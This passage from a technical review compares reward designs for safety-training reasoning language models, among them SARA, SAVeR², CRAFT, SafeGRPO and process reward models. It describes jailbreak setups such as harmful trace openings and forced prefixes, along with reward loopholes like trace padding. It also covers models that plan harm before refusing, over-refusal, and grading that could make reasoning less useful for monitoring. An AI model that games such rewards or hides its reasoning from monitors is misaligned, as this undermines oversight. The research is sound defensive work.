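The second step takes most of the blame. The three changes add up to −0.60, which is exactly the overall change from 0.60 to 0. This always works, because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

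(V1 − V0) + (V2 − V1) + (V3 − V2) = V3 − V0

GRPO would give all three steps the same negative advantage. Using the raw values as rewards would be no better, because they are never negative and would make the third step look worst even though most of the damage came before it. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) uses differences in average accuracy between adjacent steps because raw accuracy is never negative. It reports that most of these differences are zero, so its method looks a few steps ahead for the next real change and gives the current step a discounted share of it.

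Small changes are hard to measure. With 20 continuations per point, the drop of 0.45 is about 3.5 times its standard error, which is convincing, but the drop of 0.05 is too small to distinguish from noise. Detecting it at two standard errors would take almost 800 continuations per point.

Differences of this kind are a case of potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and each move from one state to the next earns an extra reward of

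γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor of the original task. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, whatever the potential, and that no other kind of added reward is safe in this way without further assumptions about the task. With γ = 1, the cancellation above explains why. If every finished response has a potential of zero, shaping adds the same total, −Φ(prompt), to every response to a given prompt, so the best response stays the best. In the example, the final potential is the judge's verdict itself, and the total is the verdict minus a constant, which also preserves the ranking.

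The theorem concerns the best possible behaviour and does not guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several algorithms, shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with the potential as its initial estimates of value, so shaping can speed up or slow down learning depending on how good the potential is. According to *Length Value Model* (2026), the theorem no longer applies directly if the potential changes while the model trains, which happens whenever someone keeps re-estimating step values from the current model.

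Some researchers deliberately give up the guarantee. *SHAPE* (2026) lowers γ for longer segments of reasoning. If γ is 0.9, discounting takes 0.09 off the reward for a segment that leaves the potential at 0.9, but only 0.01 off for one that leaves it at 0.1. This discourages padding when the answer is nearly settled but leaves room to explore when it isn't. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the prompt has a potential of zero and the shaping terms reduce to the score of the finished response. The intermediate sentences then don't need to be scored, but training again has only one score per response.

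For safety, all these values share the main weakness of AlphaAlign's critic, because they don't penalize a step that sets out a working attack if the model reliably refuses afterwards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the same gap in mathematics, where a step's correctness can be unrelated to whether it leads to a correct answer. Training for a safe trace as well as a safe answer requires evaluating the content of the steps.

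### Judging the steps directly

A process reward model can do this if it learns from labels on the steps themselves. In *AURA*, Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) built one for everyday physical dangers, such as an assistant encouraging a driver to answer a text message. They use it only to guide generation, not to train the model that writes the answers. The answering model critiques two of its own drafts, then writes up to eight new responses with that critique in the prompt. The process reward model picks the response with the highest average step score.

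GPT-4o produced the training labels. It marked whether each step in 15,011 responses, most of them seven steps long, followed from the earlier steps and whether the step relied on a dangerous action. A second automatic check removed doubtful cases. Human annotators checked a sample of the questions and whole responses, but not the step labels.

The resulting model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, detects unsafe steps with an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe steps found, and 1 is perfect.) Process reward models built for mathematics and general reasoning scored between 0.32 and 0.37 on the same test, so being good at checking logic does not make a model good at detecting danger. The Qwen-based model scored 0.94 on first steps and 0.93 on last steps, but only about 0.73 to 0.76 on steps two to four. This is a problem for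 credit assignment because a final score is least informative about the middle steps. The model also missed risks that a step only implied, such as hiking on exposed ridges in a thunderstorm.

On CoSafe, a set of multi-turn attacks, AURA cut the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-7B from 15% to 8%. Without the self-critique the rate was 12%, so the step scores account for less than half of the improvement. Averaging the scores may partly explain this. If each step can earn 1 point for coherence and 1 for safety, a seven-step response with one dangerous step averages 1.86, while a safe response with two incoherent steps averages 1.71, so the method picks the dangerous one.

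### Learning blame from labels on whole episodes

Labeling individual steps is expensive, so a third approach tries to infer step labels from labels on whole episodes. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) tested this approach on 12 simulated control tasks in which walking robots and vehicles have to stay within a safety limit that the learner is never given. They have not applied it to language models.

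A neural network reads an episode moment by moment and outputs a factor between 0 and 1 for each. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode has not yet broken the limit. For example, factors of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.20 give a probability of 0.19. The negative logarithm of each factor is that moment's cost. The costs here are 0.02, 0.03 and 1.61, so the third moment accounts for nearly all of the total. The network trains only on labels of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for an episode or its opening part. It learns to assign low factors to moments that are common in unacceptable episodes and rare in acceptable ones. A standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning then keeps the total cost low while the robot pursues its task.

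In all eight tasks of the main comparison, the trained policies stayed within the limit on average, while a simpler method with the same information exceeded it in five. TraCeS also needed 4% to 67% fewer labelled episodes. Low and colleagues checked the blame against the simulator's hidden record and found that the blame typically peaked near the moment when the robot crossed the limit.

Applying this to reasoning traces would assume that a violation can't be undone. That assumption fits a rule against writing dangerous instructions anywhere in the trace, but not a judge of the final answer, because a model can start badly and recover, as RECAP trains it to do. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) applies a similar product to language-model reasoning, where each factor is the probability that a step does not put the correct answer out of reach.

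### When step scores make the output shorter

The main objection to step-level rewards is that they can destroy the model's output. *PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using only scores from a process reward model, and the trained model's responses gradually shrank to meaningless strings.

Ding and colleagues offer an explanation, with a proof they call incomplete. Their method compares each step's score with an average, so a necessary but unremarkable early step gets a negative advantage. If 20 early tokens have an advantage of −0.1 each and a later token has +1, the early total of −2 outweighs the later gain. The model becomes less likely to write the opening, and therefore less likely to reach the good step.

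Their remedy adds the result of the whole response to every token:

advantage of a token = (step score − 0.5) ÷ 0.289 + (final reward − group mean)

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a group with as many right answers as wrong ones and final rewards of +1 and −1, a mediocre step with a score of 0.3 gets +0.31 in a correct solution and −1.69 in a wrong one. A step with a score of 0.9 gets +0.38 even in a wrong solution, so the final reward does not always decide the sign.

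With this change, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 64.4% on MATH500, compared with 61.2% for GRPO. But the model reached 64.0% when the average step score was added to the final reward, which leaves one number per response. The difference is two problems out of 500, so most of the gain came from having a process reward model and very little from spreading its scores over the tokens. The process reward model raised the time per training step from 47 to 81 seconds and occupied eight more GPUs. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) uses a weighted version of the same averaging for data-analysis agents.

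The remedy is also fragile. When Ding and colleagues replaced the fixed constants with a mean and standard deviation calculated from the current responses, accuracy rose at first and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. Accuracy depended even more on where the steps begin and end. They normally divide a response where the model is most uncertain about the next token. Dividing it into equal parts gave 29.8% accuracy, and dividing it at random gave 2.4%, far below GRPO without any step scores.

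STAIR seems to avoid the collapse, probably because it trains on pairs of continuations of the same text and never penalises an opening for being below average. After the format fine-tuning, Llama's responses to StrongREJECT prompts averaged 524 tokens. Three rounds of step-level training cut that to 320, but Llama's average response to ordinary requests in AlpacaEval grew from 552 tokens to 608.

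Ding and colleagues tested their remedy only on mathematics, where a meaningless string is a wrong answer, so the final reward discourages it. On a harmful prompt, a judge that checks only for harm would score the same string as safe and reward it. Safety training would have to discourage meaningless output through harmless prompts or a judge that also requires a proper refusal.

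## SARA and SAVeR²: grading the reasoning and the answer separately

Separating a reasoning trace from the answer is easier than dividing the reasoning into steps, because a marker in the text shows where the trace ends. Zhou and colleagues developed SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), which grades the trace and the answer separately when a prompt is harmful, after finding that reasoning models distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones more clearly just before answering than just before reasoning.

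### Harmful and harmless prompts inside the model

At every token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Zhou and colleagues recorded hidden states for 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts at two points, just before the trace and just before the answer. They projected the states onto the two directions of greatest variation, then measured the distance between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups. The last two columns below show how often the trace and the answer disagreed on safety for StrongREJECT prompts, first in normal use and then when the researchers inserted harmful text at the start of the trace.

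| Model | Distance before the trace | Distance before the answer | Disagreement, normal use | Disagreement, harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 18.6 | 49.6 | 23.6% | 28.8% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 8.5 | 59.1 | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 15.2 | 64.1 | 0% | 1.6% |

The two groups are 2.7 to 7 times as far apart before the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this gap comes from training that rewards only safe answers, and that it explains why a safe answer can follow unsafe reasoning. GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, counts against the second claim because it shows the same pattern as the other two models, yet its traces and answers almost never differ in safety. The measurement also gives little information about what happens during reasoning. Zhou and colleagues obtained the hidden state before the answer by inserting the answer marker right after the marker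 that opens the trace, so the model had not reasoned at all.

Disagreement between the trace and the answer is a better reason to grade the trace. In R1-Qwen3-8B, another R1 derivative, a harmful opening raised the rate of disagreement from 3% to 33%. The share of traces that recognised the harm and turned away from it fell from 91% to 53%, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99% to 88%.

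### SARA's reward

SARA uses two judges for harmful prompts. A guard model from IBM rates the safety of the trace and of the answer separately, each from 0 to 1. The second judge reads the trace one sentence at a time. It looks for a sentence that recognises the request as harmful and uses this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. A sentence that mentions the danger but carries on planning doesn't count. If the first qualifying sentence comes after k others in a trace of N sentences, then

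awareness = 1 − k ÷ N

reward = ½ × trace safety × awareness + ½ × answer safety

Awareness is 0 if no sentence qualifies. For harmless prompts, a third model rates how much the answer refuses or hedges, and the trace does not affect the reward.

Suppose four responses to a harmful prompt all end in a perfectly safe refusal, and the guard model rates every trace 0.9. Each trace has 20 sentences. Explicit recognition of the harm appears in the fifth sentence of the first trace and the 17th sentence of the second, but nowhere in the other two.

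| First qualifying sentence | Awareness | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.8 | 0.86 | +1.68 |
| 17th | 0.2 | 0.59 | −0.15 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 | −0.76 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 | −0.76 |

A judge that read only the answers would give all four responses the same score, so the group would produce no update. SARA gets a signal from this group because its judge also reads the traces. But SARA uses DAPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage. The last two refusals get −0.76 although nothing is wrong with them, and in the first response, the four sentences before the one that recognises the danger get the same +1.68 as that sentence. SARA's judge has already found the sentence that deserves the credit, but SARA doesn't use its location to assign credit.

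The formula also has a loophole that lets a model raise its reward by writing more after it has decided to refuse. Recognising the harm in the fifth sentence earns an awareness score of 0.6 in a 10-sentence trace and 0.9 in a 40-sentence trace.

As in RECAP, half of the training prompts come with misleading text at the start of the trace. For a harmful prompt, this text is a fixed opening that promises a detailed plan, followed by 100 tokens from a much less safe 1.5-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues built their test attack the same way but with different prompts, so both SARA and RECAP had already trained on this kind of attack.

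### What SARA changed

Zhou and colleagues trained SARA and RECAP on the same 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. The table gives percentages, and higher is better. "Attack" means StrongREJECT with a harmful opening, and "normal" means harmful prompts from the SafeChain dataset without one.

| Model and method | Traces recognising harm, attack | Safe answers, attack | Trace and answer agree, attack | Traces recognising harm, normal | Safe answers, normal | XSTest questions answered |
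|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen3-8B, original | 53.4 | 87.9 | 66.8 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 66.5 |
| With RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 | 71.0 | 98.8 | 76.0 |
| With SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 | 72.8 | 95.4 | 88.0 |
| R1-Qwen-14B, original | 32.9 | 53.7 | 74.4 | 33.8 | 64.0 | 92.7 |
| With RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 75.8 | 96.6 | 93.0 |
| With SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 84.7 | 80.4 | 95.0 | 93.8 |

SARA's lead over RECAP in recognising harm was largest when the smaller model was under attack, but its answers were slightly less safe than RECAP's in every comparison. Across 313 attacks, the smaller model gave 8 unsafe answers with SARA and 2 with RECAP, and the larger model gave 13 and 3. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed within a point of the original models'. Under H-CoT, an attack that targets the model's safety reasoning, 44% to 50% of answers were still unsafe with either method.

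A trace counts as safe if a single sentence in it recognises harm, even if the text before that sentence is harmful. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the SARA model briefly continues a plan to sabotage an aircraft before it stops and refuses. The results therefore show that the model changes course more often, but not how much dangerous material it writes first.

To find out which part of the reward mattered, Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller model with different versions of it and repeated the attack.

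| What the reward scores | Traces recognising harm | Safe answers | Trace and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 70.9 |
| Trace safety only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 84.4 |
| Awareness only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 81.5 |
| Full SARA reward | 75.1 | 97.4 | 85.3 |

All four versions give the whole response a single score, so their results differ entirely because of what the judges evaluate. A plain safety score for the trace produced almost as much agreement as the full reward, and the answers were as safe as RECAP's. Rewarding awareness alone made the answers less safe.

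The misleading openings raised the smaller model's recognition of harm under attack from 62.9% to 75.1%, but lowered it in normal use from 89.0% to 72.8%. On the larger model, they made almost no difference under attack and lowered recognition in normal use by ten percentage points.

The same judge supplied the awareness reward and measured the recognition rate, so the model might have learned only to score well with that particular judge. Zhou and colleagues repeated the measurement with two other judges. With the smaller model under attack, SARA's recognition rate was 15 points higher than RECAP's according to one judge and 18 points higher according to the other, close to the original 17. Human annotators also agreed with the original judge on 93 of 100 traces from the larger model.

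### Four grades and a protected update

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment further and tried to prevent safety training from damaging other abilities. They applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter R1 and to derivatives with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Training starts with a warm-up in which the model imitates traces and answers that a stronger model wrote for 100 harmful prompts. In each trace, the stronger model assesses the request, identifies the danger and justifies a refusal. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a training reward of 0.75 with the warm-up and 0.42 without it. After 100 steps, the rewards were 0.89 and 0.72.

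The next stage selects prompts by difficulty. The warmed-up model answers each candidate prompt several times, and the prompt's difficulty is 1 minus the average reward. Sun and colleagues discard the easiest tenth and sample from the rest with a weight proportional to

exp( −(difficulty − mean difficulty)² ÷ (2 × variance) )

A prompt two standard deviations harder than average gets 14% of the weight of an average one. This favours prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so fewer groups should have identical scores. When Sun and colleagues chose prompts at random, training didn't converge.

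During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o gives each response to a harmful prompt four grades between 0 and 1:

- **Safety reasoning:** whether the trace identifies the risks without exploring harmful details.
- **Non-maliciousness:** whether the trace and the answer are free of harmful content, although the published grading instructions mention only the answer.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer follows from the trace and takes the same position on safety.
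- **Usefulness:** whether the answer refuses clearly and offers safe advice.

Another model writes guidelines for each prompt in advance, listing, for example, the risks that a good trace should identify. The guidelines reduced GPT-4o's average error relative to human grades from 0.16 to 0.10.

SAVeR² adds the four grades with equal weight, and GRPO turns the sum into one advantage for all the tokens. Like SARA, SAVeR² adds information to the reward but doesn't assign it to specific parts of the response. A consistency grade of 0 means that the trace and the answer contradict each other, but the update can't correct only the part that is wrong.

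The remaining component protects reasoning ability. Training produces one update from the safety prompts and another from problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Each update is a list of changes to the model's parameters. If the dot product of the two lists is negative, the safety update would make the model worse at the reasoning problems, at least for small steps. SAVeR² then removes the conflicting part. With s for the safety update and r for the reasoning update, the formula is

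corrected s = s − (s · r ÷ |r|²) × r

Suppose the model has two parameters, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so the corrected safety update is (0, 0.8). It no longer moves the first parameter in the opposite direction to r, and its effect on the second is unchanged. If the dot product is zero or positive, s stays the same.

Sun and colleagues prove that any remaining loss of reward on the reasoning problems is limited by a sum of terms that depend on the square of the step size, so small steps keep it small. However, the proof covers only the reasoning objective used in training. SAVeR² also calculates r only from the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety update, because strong conflicts would remove much of that update. This weakens the protection, especially for the problems that safety training threatens most.

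### What SAVeR² changed

Each cell below gives percentages for the original model, plain GRPO with a single safety score, and SAVeR². The first column of results comes from Beyond Safe Answers (BSA), a test set for the safety of both the reasoning and the answer.

| Model | Safe reasoning, BSA | Safe answers, WildJailbreak | General ability, mean of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 11.0 / 26.6 / 30.6 | 56.0 / 93.2 / 98.0 | 45.9 / 44.2 / 47.4 |
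| R1-Qwen-7B | 24.6 / 27.3 / 77.9 | 53.2 / 99.2 / 98.4 | 65.5 / 61.8 / 64.8 |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 38.4 / 40.9 / 76.3 | 56.0 / 95.2 / 100.0 | 73.4 / 72.5 / 73.8 |

On the two larger models, plain GRPO made nearly all the answers safe but hardly improved the safety of the reasoning. SAVeR² improved both. On the full R1, SAVeR² raised the score for safe reasoning from 38.0% to 73.0%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

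SAVeR² differs from plain GRPO in more than the number of grades, so Sun and colleagues also removed its components one at a time on the 7-billion-parameter model. The full method scored 78.0 on a BSA measure that combines reasoning and answers. The score fell to 52.1 without the safety-reasoning grade, 47.9 without the consistency grade and 46.1 without the non-maliciousness grade. The criteria clearly matter, but it is less clear that they need separate grades, because no version used one grader to apply them all at once.

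The evidence for the projection is weaker. Without it, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH500 and from 33.7% to 32.5% on a set of 166 coding problems, where the difference was two problems.

The largest drawback is over-refusal. The table's safety results for the 7-billion-parameter model match those of a version trained without harmless prompts that look dangerous. That version refused an average of 48% of harmless questions across three test sets, compared with 5% for the original model. Adding such prompts, with graders that reward the model for recognising them as safe and answering, reduced the refusal rate to 22% but also lowered the share of safe answers on WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 95.6%.

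### Separate weights for the trace and the answer

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) give the reasoning trace and the answer different updates. They first trained ordinary language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to reason before answering. In about 15% of the unsafe responses that remained, either sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer or faulty reasoning led to a safe one.

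For each harmful prompt, the model writes five responses, and GPT-4o scores the harmfulness of each trace, each answer and each full response. Pairs with sufficiently different overall scores become training data for DPO, the method that STAIR uses to compare steps. Hu and colleagues calculate the DPO loss once for the trace and once for the answer, then combine the two:

w = difference in trace harm ÷ (difference in trace harm + difference in answer harm)

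loss = w × trace loss + (1 − w) × answer loss

If the rejected trace is more harmful than the preferred one by 0.8 and the answers differ by 0.2, the trace gets 80% of the weight. If the preferred response has a trace that is more harmful by 0.1 but an answer that is less harmful by 0.5, the trace weight w is −0.25. The negative weight reverses the trace loss, so training favours the less harmful trace even though it belongs to the rejected response. This signal separates the trace from the answer, but the many tokens within each part still share a weight.

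On Llama 3.1 8B, Hu and colleagues compared the weighted method with standard DPO on the same data. The average attack success rate was 0.81% with the weights and 1.83% without them, and accuracy on MMLU was slightly higher with them. This is direct evidence for separate weights, but about four fifths of the difference comes from requests in codes and ciphers, on which standard DPO's results varied widely. On the other attacks, the averages were close, at about 1.0% with the weights and 1.2% without them.

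The weights also depend on how reliably the judge can score a trace. When Hu and colleagues reworded the judge's instructions, the old and new scores correlated at 0.91 for answers but only 0.58 for traces. Other methods that ask a language model to grade reasoning may have the same problem.

### Checking verdicts inside the trace

One way to avoid grading free-form reasoning is to make the model state verdicts that a program can check. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that read images and text. A harmless picture and a harmless sentence can be dangerous together, such as a photograph of two cleaning products and a question about mixing them. The model has to describe the image, state in tags whether the image, the text and their combination are each safe, and then answer or refuse.

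The training data is about 3,000 image-text pairs with safety labels from GPT-5. The reward is 0 if the tags are missing or out of order, or if the verdict on the combination is wrong. Otherwise, it is the average of two scores. The verdict score is 0.5 for the correct verdict on the combination, plus 0.25 each for correct verdicts on the image and the text. The answer score is 1 if a keyword search shows that the model refused or answered as it should, and 0 if not. A response that refuses correctly but gets only the image verdict wrong therefore gets a reward of (0.75 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.875.

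GRPO again gives this number to every token, so a wrong verdict on the image doesn't get its own update. The program also doesn't check the reasoning between the tags, which could be unsafe or unrelated to the verdicts.

Rong and colleagues trained two Qwen3-VL models. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average safety score against attacks from 89.3 to 99.0 out of 100, and its score on pairs that are dangerous only in combination from 86.5 to 94.3. The model refused 20% of harmless requests, compared with 21% before training, while a supervised method that teaches safety reasoning raised the rate to 64%. Versions trained with only the verdict reward or only the behaviour reward were less safe than the full method.

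### The case against grading the trace

Grading a trace may teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable. OpenAI's policy is to avoid such grading during reinforcement learning. In a May 2026 post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company disclosed that it had mistakenly graded some models' reasoning (their chain of thought, or CoT). It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but it expects that enough of this pressure would make it less useful.

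Sun and colleagues argue for grading the reasoning trace because it can expose harmful details even when the answer is a refusal. This is a good reason if the aim is to keep dangerous instructions out of the text, but a much weaker one if the aim is to learn from the trace what the model is actually doing. SARA's additional judges don't settle whether the trace shows this, since they read the same text as the original judge.

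One of Hu and colleagues' tests suggests that a model's refusals can be largely independent of its written reasoning. When they prompted their 3-billion-parameter model to skip the reasoning and answer immediately, the attack success rate rose only from 0.58% to 0.76%.

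## CRAFT: a reward computed from the model's hidden states

A judge that reads the reasoning trace can only grade what the model writes down. *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduced CRAFT, a method that also scores the hidden state the model computes as it finishes reasoning.

CRAFT targets superficial safety alignment, in which a model gives a safe answer even though its reasoning failed to deal with the risk. The term comes from *Beyond Safe Answers* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). In an example from *TRACE* (2026), a reasoning-safety benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model sets out detailed ways to get around drug detection and then refuses to help. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) suggests that training on simple refusals may cause this, because such training corrects the answer but not the model's habit of following instructions while it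 reasons.

### Sorting traces by hidden state

Each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, at every token. The model calculates the next token's probabilities from the last layer's state. The individual numbers rarely mean much to a human reader, but researchers can compare whole states, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for states that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular states and −1 for states that point in opposite directions.

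Luo and colleagues use the hidden state at the last token of the reasoning trace. Their training data comes from R2D-R1, a dataset in which each trace is labelled safe, unsafe or "rethink". "Rethink" traces are not clearly harmful but need reconsideration. A model labelled its own traces, and Llama Guard checked the labels. CRAFT uses 2,500 harmful prompts from this dataset and some harmless ones.

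Even before CRAFT training, safe, unsafe and rethink traces have different average hidden states. The rethink average is much closer to the unsafe average than to the safe one. Along the line from safe to unsafe, it lies 79% of the way for R1-Llama-8B and 83% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. For the Qwen model, it is also farther from that line than the safe and unsafe averages are from each other. Luo and colleagues' description of rethink traces as an intermediate group is therefore only partly right.

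The first phase of CRAFT trains a small network, the projection head, to turn each state into a shorter list of numbers, z. It also maintains a centre for each group. One part of the training loss is

max(0, margin − cos(z, safe centre) + cos(z, unsafe centre)) + weight × (1 − cos(z, rethink centre))

With a margin of 0.5, a trace with cosines of 0.8 to the safe centre and 0.1 to the unsafe one adds nothing to the first term, while a trace with cosines of 0.4 and 0.3 adds 0.4. The formula doesn't use the trace's label, so taken literally it would pull unsafe traces towards the safe centre too. The implementation presumably treats the two groups differently. A second part of the loss pulls together two versions of the same trace, such as the original and a paraphrase, and pushes other traces away, which should make z depend less on wording.

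The third part trains another small network, the safety head, to estimate from z how safe the trace is. Its targets are 1 for safe traces, 0.5 for rethink traces and 0 for unsafe ones. It also learns to match the output of a text classifier, so the hidden-state score is partly a prediction of that output.

### Three rewards and one number

The second phase is reinforcement learning with GRPO. Let p be the safety head's estimate and P the probability that the final answer is safe, according to StrongREJECT's automatic scorer. CRAFT calculates three rewards:

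latent reward = α × cos(z, safe centre) − β × cos(z, unsafe centre) + γ × cos(z, rethink centre)

text reward = 2 × P − 1

consistency reward = 1 − |p − P|

The total is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × latent reward + w₂ × text reward + w₃ × consistency reward

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request after a trace whose hidden state looks unsafe, with p = 0.2 and P = 0.95. The consistency reward is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The table compares this response with two others in the same group, using illustrative values of 1 for α, β and the three weights, and 0.5 for γ. All three states have a cosine of 0.3 to the rethink centre. The safe-looking state has cosines of 0.8 to the safe centre and 0.1 to the unsafe one, and these two values are swapped for the two unsafe-looking states.

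| Hidden state and answer | p | P | Latent | Text | Consistency | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks safe, refusal | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.70 | +1.37 |
| Looks unsafe, refusal | 0.20 | 0.95 | −0.55 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.37 |
| Looks unsafe, harmful answer | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.55 | −0.60 | 1.00 | −0.15 | −0.99 |

The text reward is the same for both refusals, so only the hidden-state terms separate them. The harmful answer gets a perfect consistency reward because an unsafe answer after unsafe-looking reasoning is consistent, and the other two terms have to offset that. A model could also raise its consistency reward by making a refusal less safe. Lowering P by 0.1 would add 0.1 × w₃ and subtract 0.2 × w₂, which raises the total reward only if w₃ is more than twice w₂.

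The consistency reward also covers the opposite mismatch, where harmless-looking reasoning leads to a harmful answer. *Chain of Risk*, a study of safety failures in reasoning models, calls these cases "escape" and the superficially safe cases "leak".

CRAFT uses internal information, but its reward, like SARA's, is still one number for the whole response. The hidden state comes from a single position, so it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. If a model plans an attack for 800 tokens and drops the plan in the last 50, the final state may look safe.

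That position may also reflect the coming answer more than the reasoning. In *Right Makes Might*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared correct solutions to the same mathematics problem. The average cosine similarity between their hidden states was about 0.4 during the reasoning and 0.84 just before the answer, which was the same for every solution. Refusals might converge in the same way, whatever reasoning came before them. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora found that a simple classifier could predict refusal or compliance from the hidden state at the first reasoning token. Given one response that refused and one that complied, it would rank the refusal as the likelier refusal at least 85% of the time. So even before the model has written any reasoning, its hidden state can encode whether it will refuse.

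Hidden-state scores can also be sensitive to wording. In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at the end of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The classifier was over 98% accurate at that position, but its accuracy fell to about chance when they forced the response to begin with "Sure, here is". They then trained a new classifier on the same requests with varied continuations, and used it to compute a penalty summed over tokens instead of a score from a single state. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, attacks that force the opening of the response succeeded 51% of the time after supervised training and never succeeded after training with their method.

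### What CRAFT changed

Luo and colleagues compared CRAFT with six other methods. The strongest of the six was IPO, which replaces unsafe reasoning steps with text that triggers safer reasoning and trains the model to prefer the result. Each cell below gives scores for the untrained model, IPO and CRAFT on a scale from 0 to 100, and lower is better in the harm columns. GPT-4o judged the traces, and StrongREJECT's scorer judged the answers. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests, and the StrongREJECT scores are averages over plain requests and two kinds of attack.

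| Model | Trace harm, JailbreakBench | Answer harm, JailbreakBench | Trace harm, StrongREJECT | Answer harm, StrongREJECT | Reasoning accuracy, mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 69.0 / 5.7 / 5.1 | 45.0 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 63.2 / 16.7 / 14.1 | 49.5 / 10.9 / 5.6 | 43.7 / 45.0 / 48.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 68.7 / 19.7 / 16.5 | 37.0 / 9.3 / 5.6 | 61.0 / 15.8 / 11.2 | 42.9 / 7.1 / 6.3 | 56.9 / 57.7 / 60.2 |

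*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* reports average improvements of 82.1% in reasoning safety and 89.6% in answer safety, measured as relative reductions in harm compared with the untrained models. Average trace harm fell from about 65 to 12, and average answer harm fell from about 44 to 4. The abstract on the paper's conference page still gives slightly lower improvements, 79.0% and 87.7%.

IPO had already achieved most of this without a hidden-state reward, cutting trace harm by about 78%. On the 100-point scale, CRAFT beats IPO by an average of about three points for traces and two and a half for answers. Under two stronger attacks, GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, CRAFT reduced trace harm by 72.1% and answer harm by 85.9%. Luo and colleagues have not tested attacks designed to fool the hidden-state score.

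As with SARA, the judge used in the tests had also supplied part of the training reward, in this case the score for the answers. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the JailbreakBench test with Llama Guard as the judge, and CRAFT again had the lowest average harm. They call Llama Guard independent, but they had also used it to check the labels behind the hidden-state score. The GPT-4o results for traces are better evidence because GPT-4o had no part in the training they describe.

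Accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems rose by 4.4 points for the R1 model and 3.3 for the Qwen model, an average relative gain of 8.0%. The largest gain in mathematics was on MATH500, where the R1 model rose from 91.8% to 98.9%, though the Qwen model fell from 95.2% to 93.8%. Luo and colleagues attribute the gains to practice on high-quality reasoning, but no part of CRAFT's reward measures whether a solution is correct. The results are good evidence against a large safety tax on these models, though the reason for the improvement remains unclear.

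Training on harmful prompts alone made the model refuse too much, as in the early TARS runs, so CRAFT added harmless prompts. It is unclear how well this worked, because CRAFT does not report over-refusal and none of its three rewards measures helpfulness.

### Which parts of the reward mattered

Luo and colleagues removed parts of CRAFT one at a time on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Without the contrastive phase, CRAFT can't calculate either hidden-state reward, so this version is ordinary GRPO with only the text reward, which scores the answer.

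| Version | Trace harm, JailbreakBench | Answer harm, JailbreakBench | Trace harm, StrongREJECT | Answer harm, StrongREJECT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.7 | 37.0 | 61.0 | 42.9 | 52.4 |
| Text reward only | 53.6 | 26.0 | 58.2 | 31.2 | 42.3 |
| No consistency reward | 44.7 | 22.8 | 51.2 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| No latent reward | 42.4 | 21.8 | 49.5 | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| No text reward | 37.3 | 16.7 | 38.2 | 19.3 | 27.9 |
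| Full CRAFT | 16.5 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 6.3 | 9.9 |

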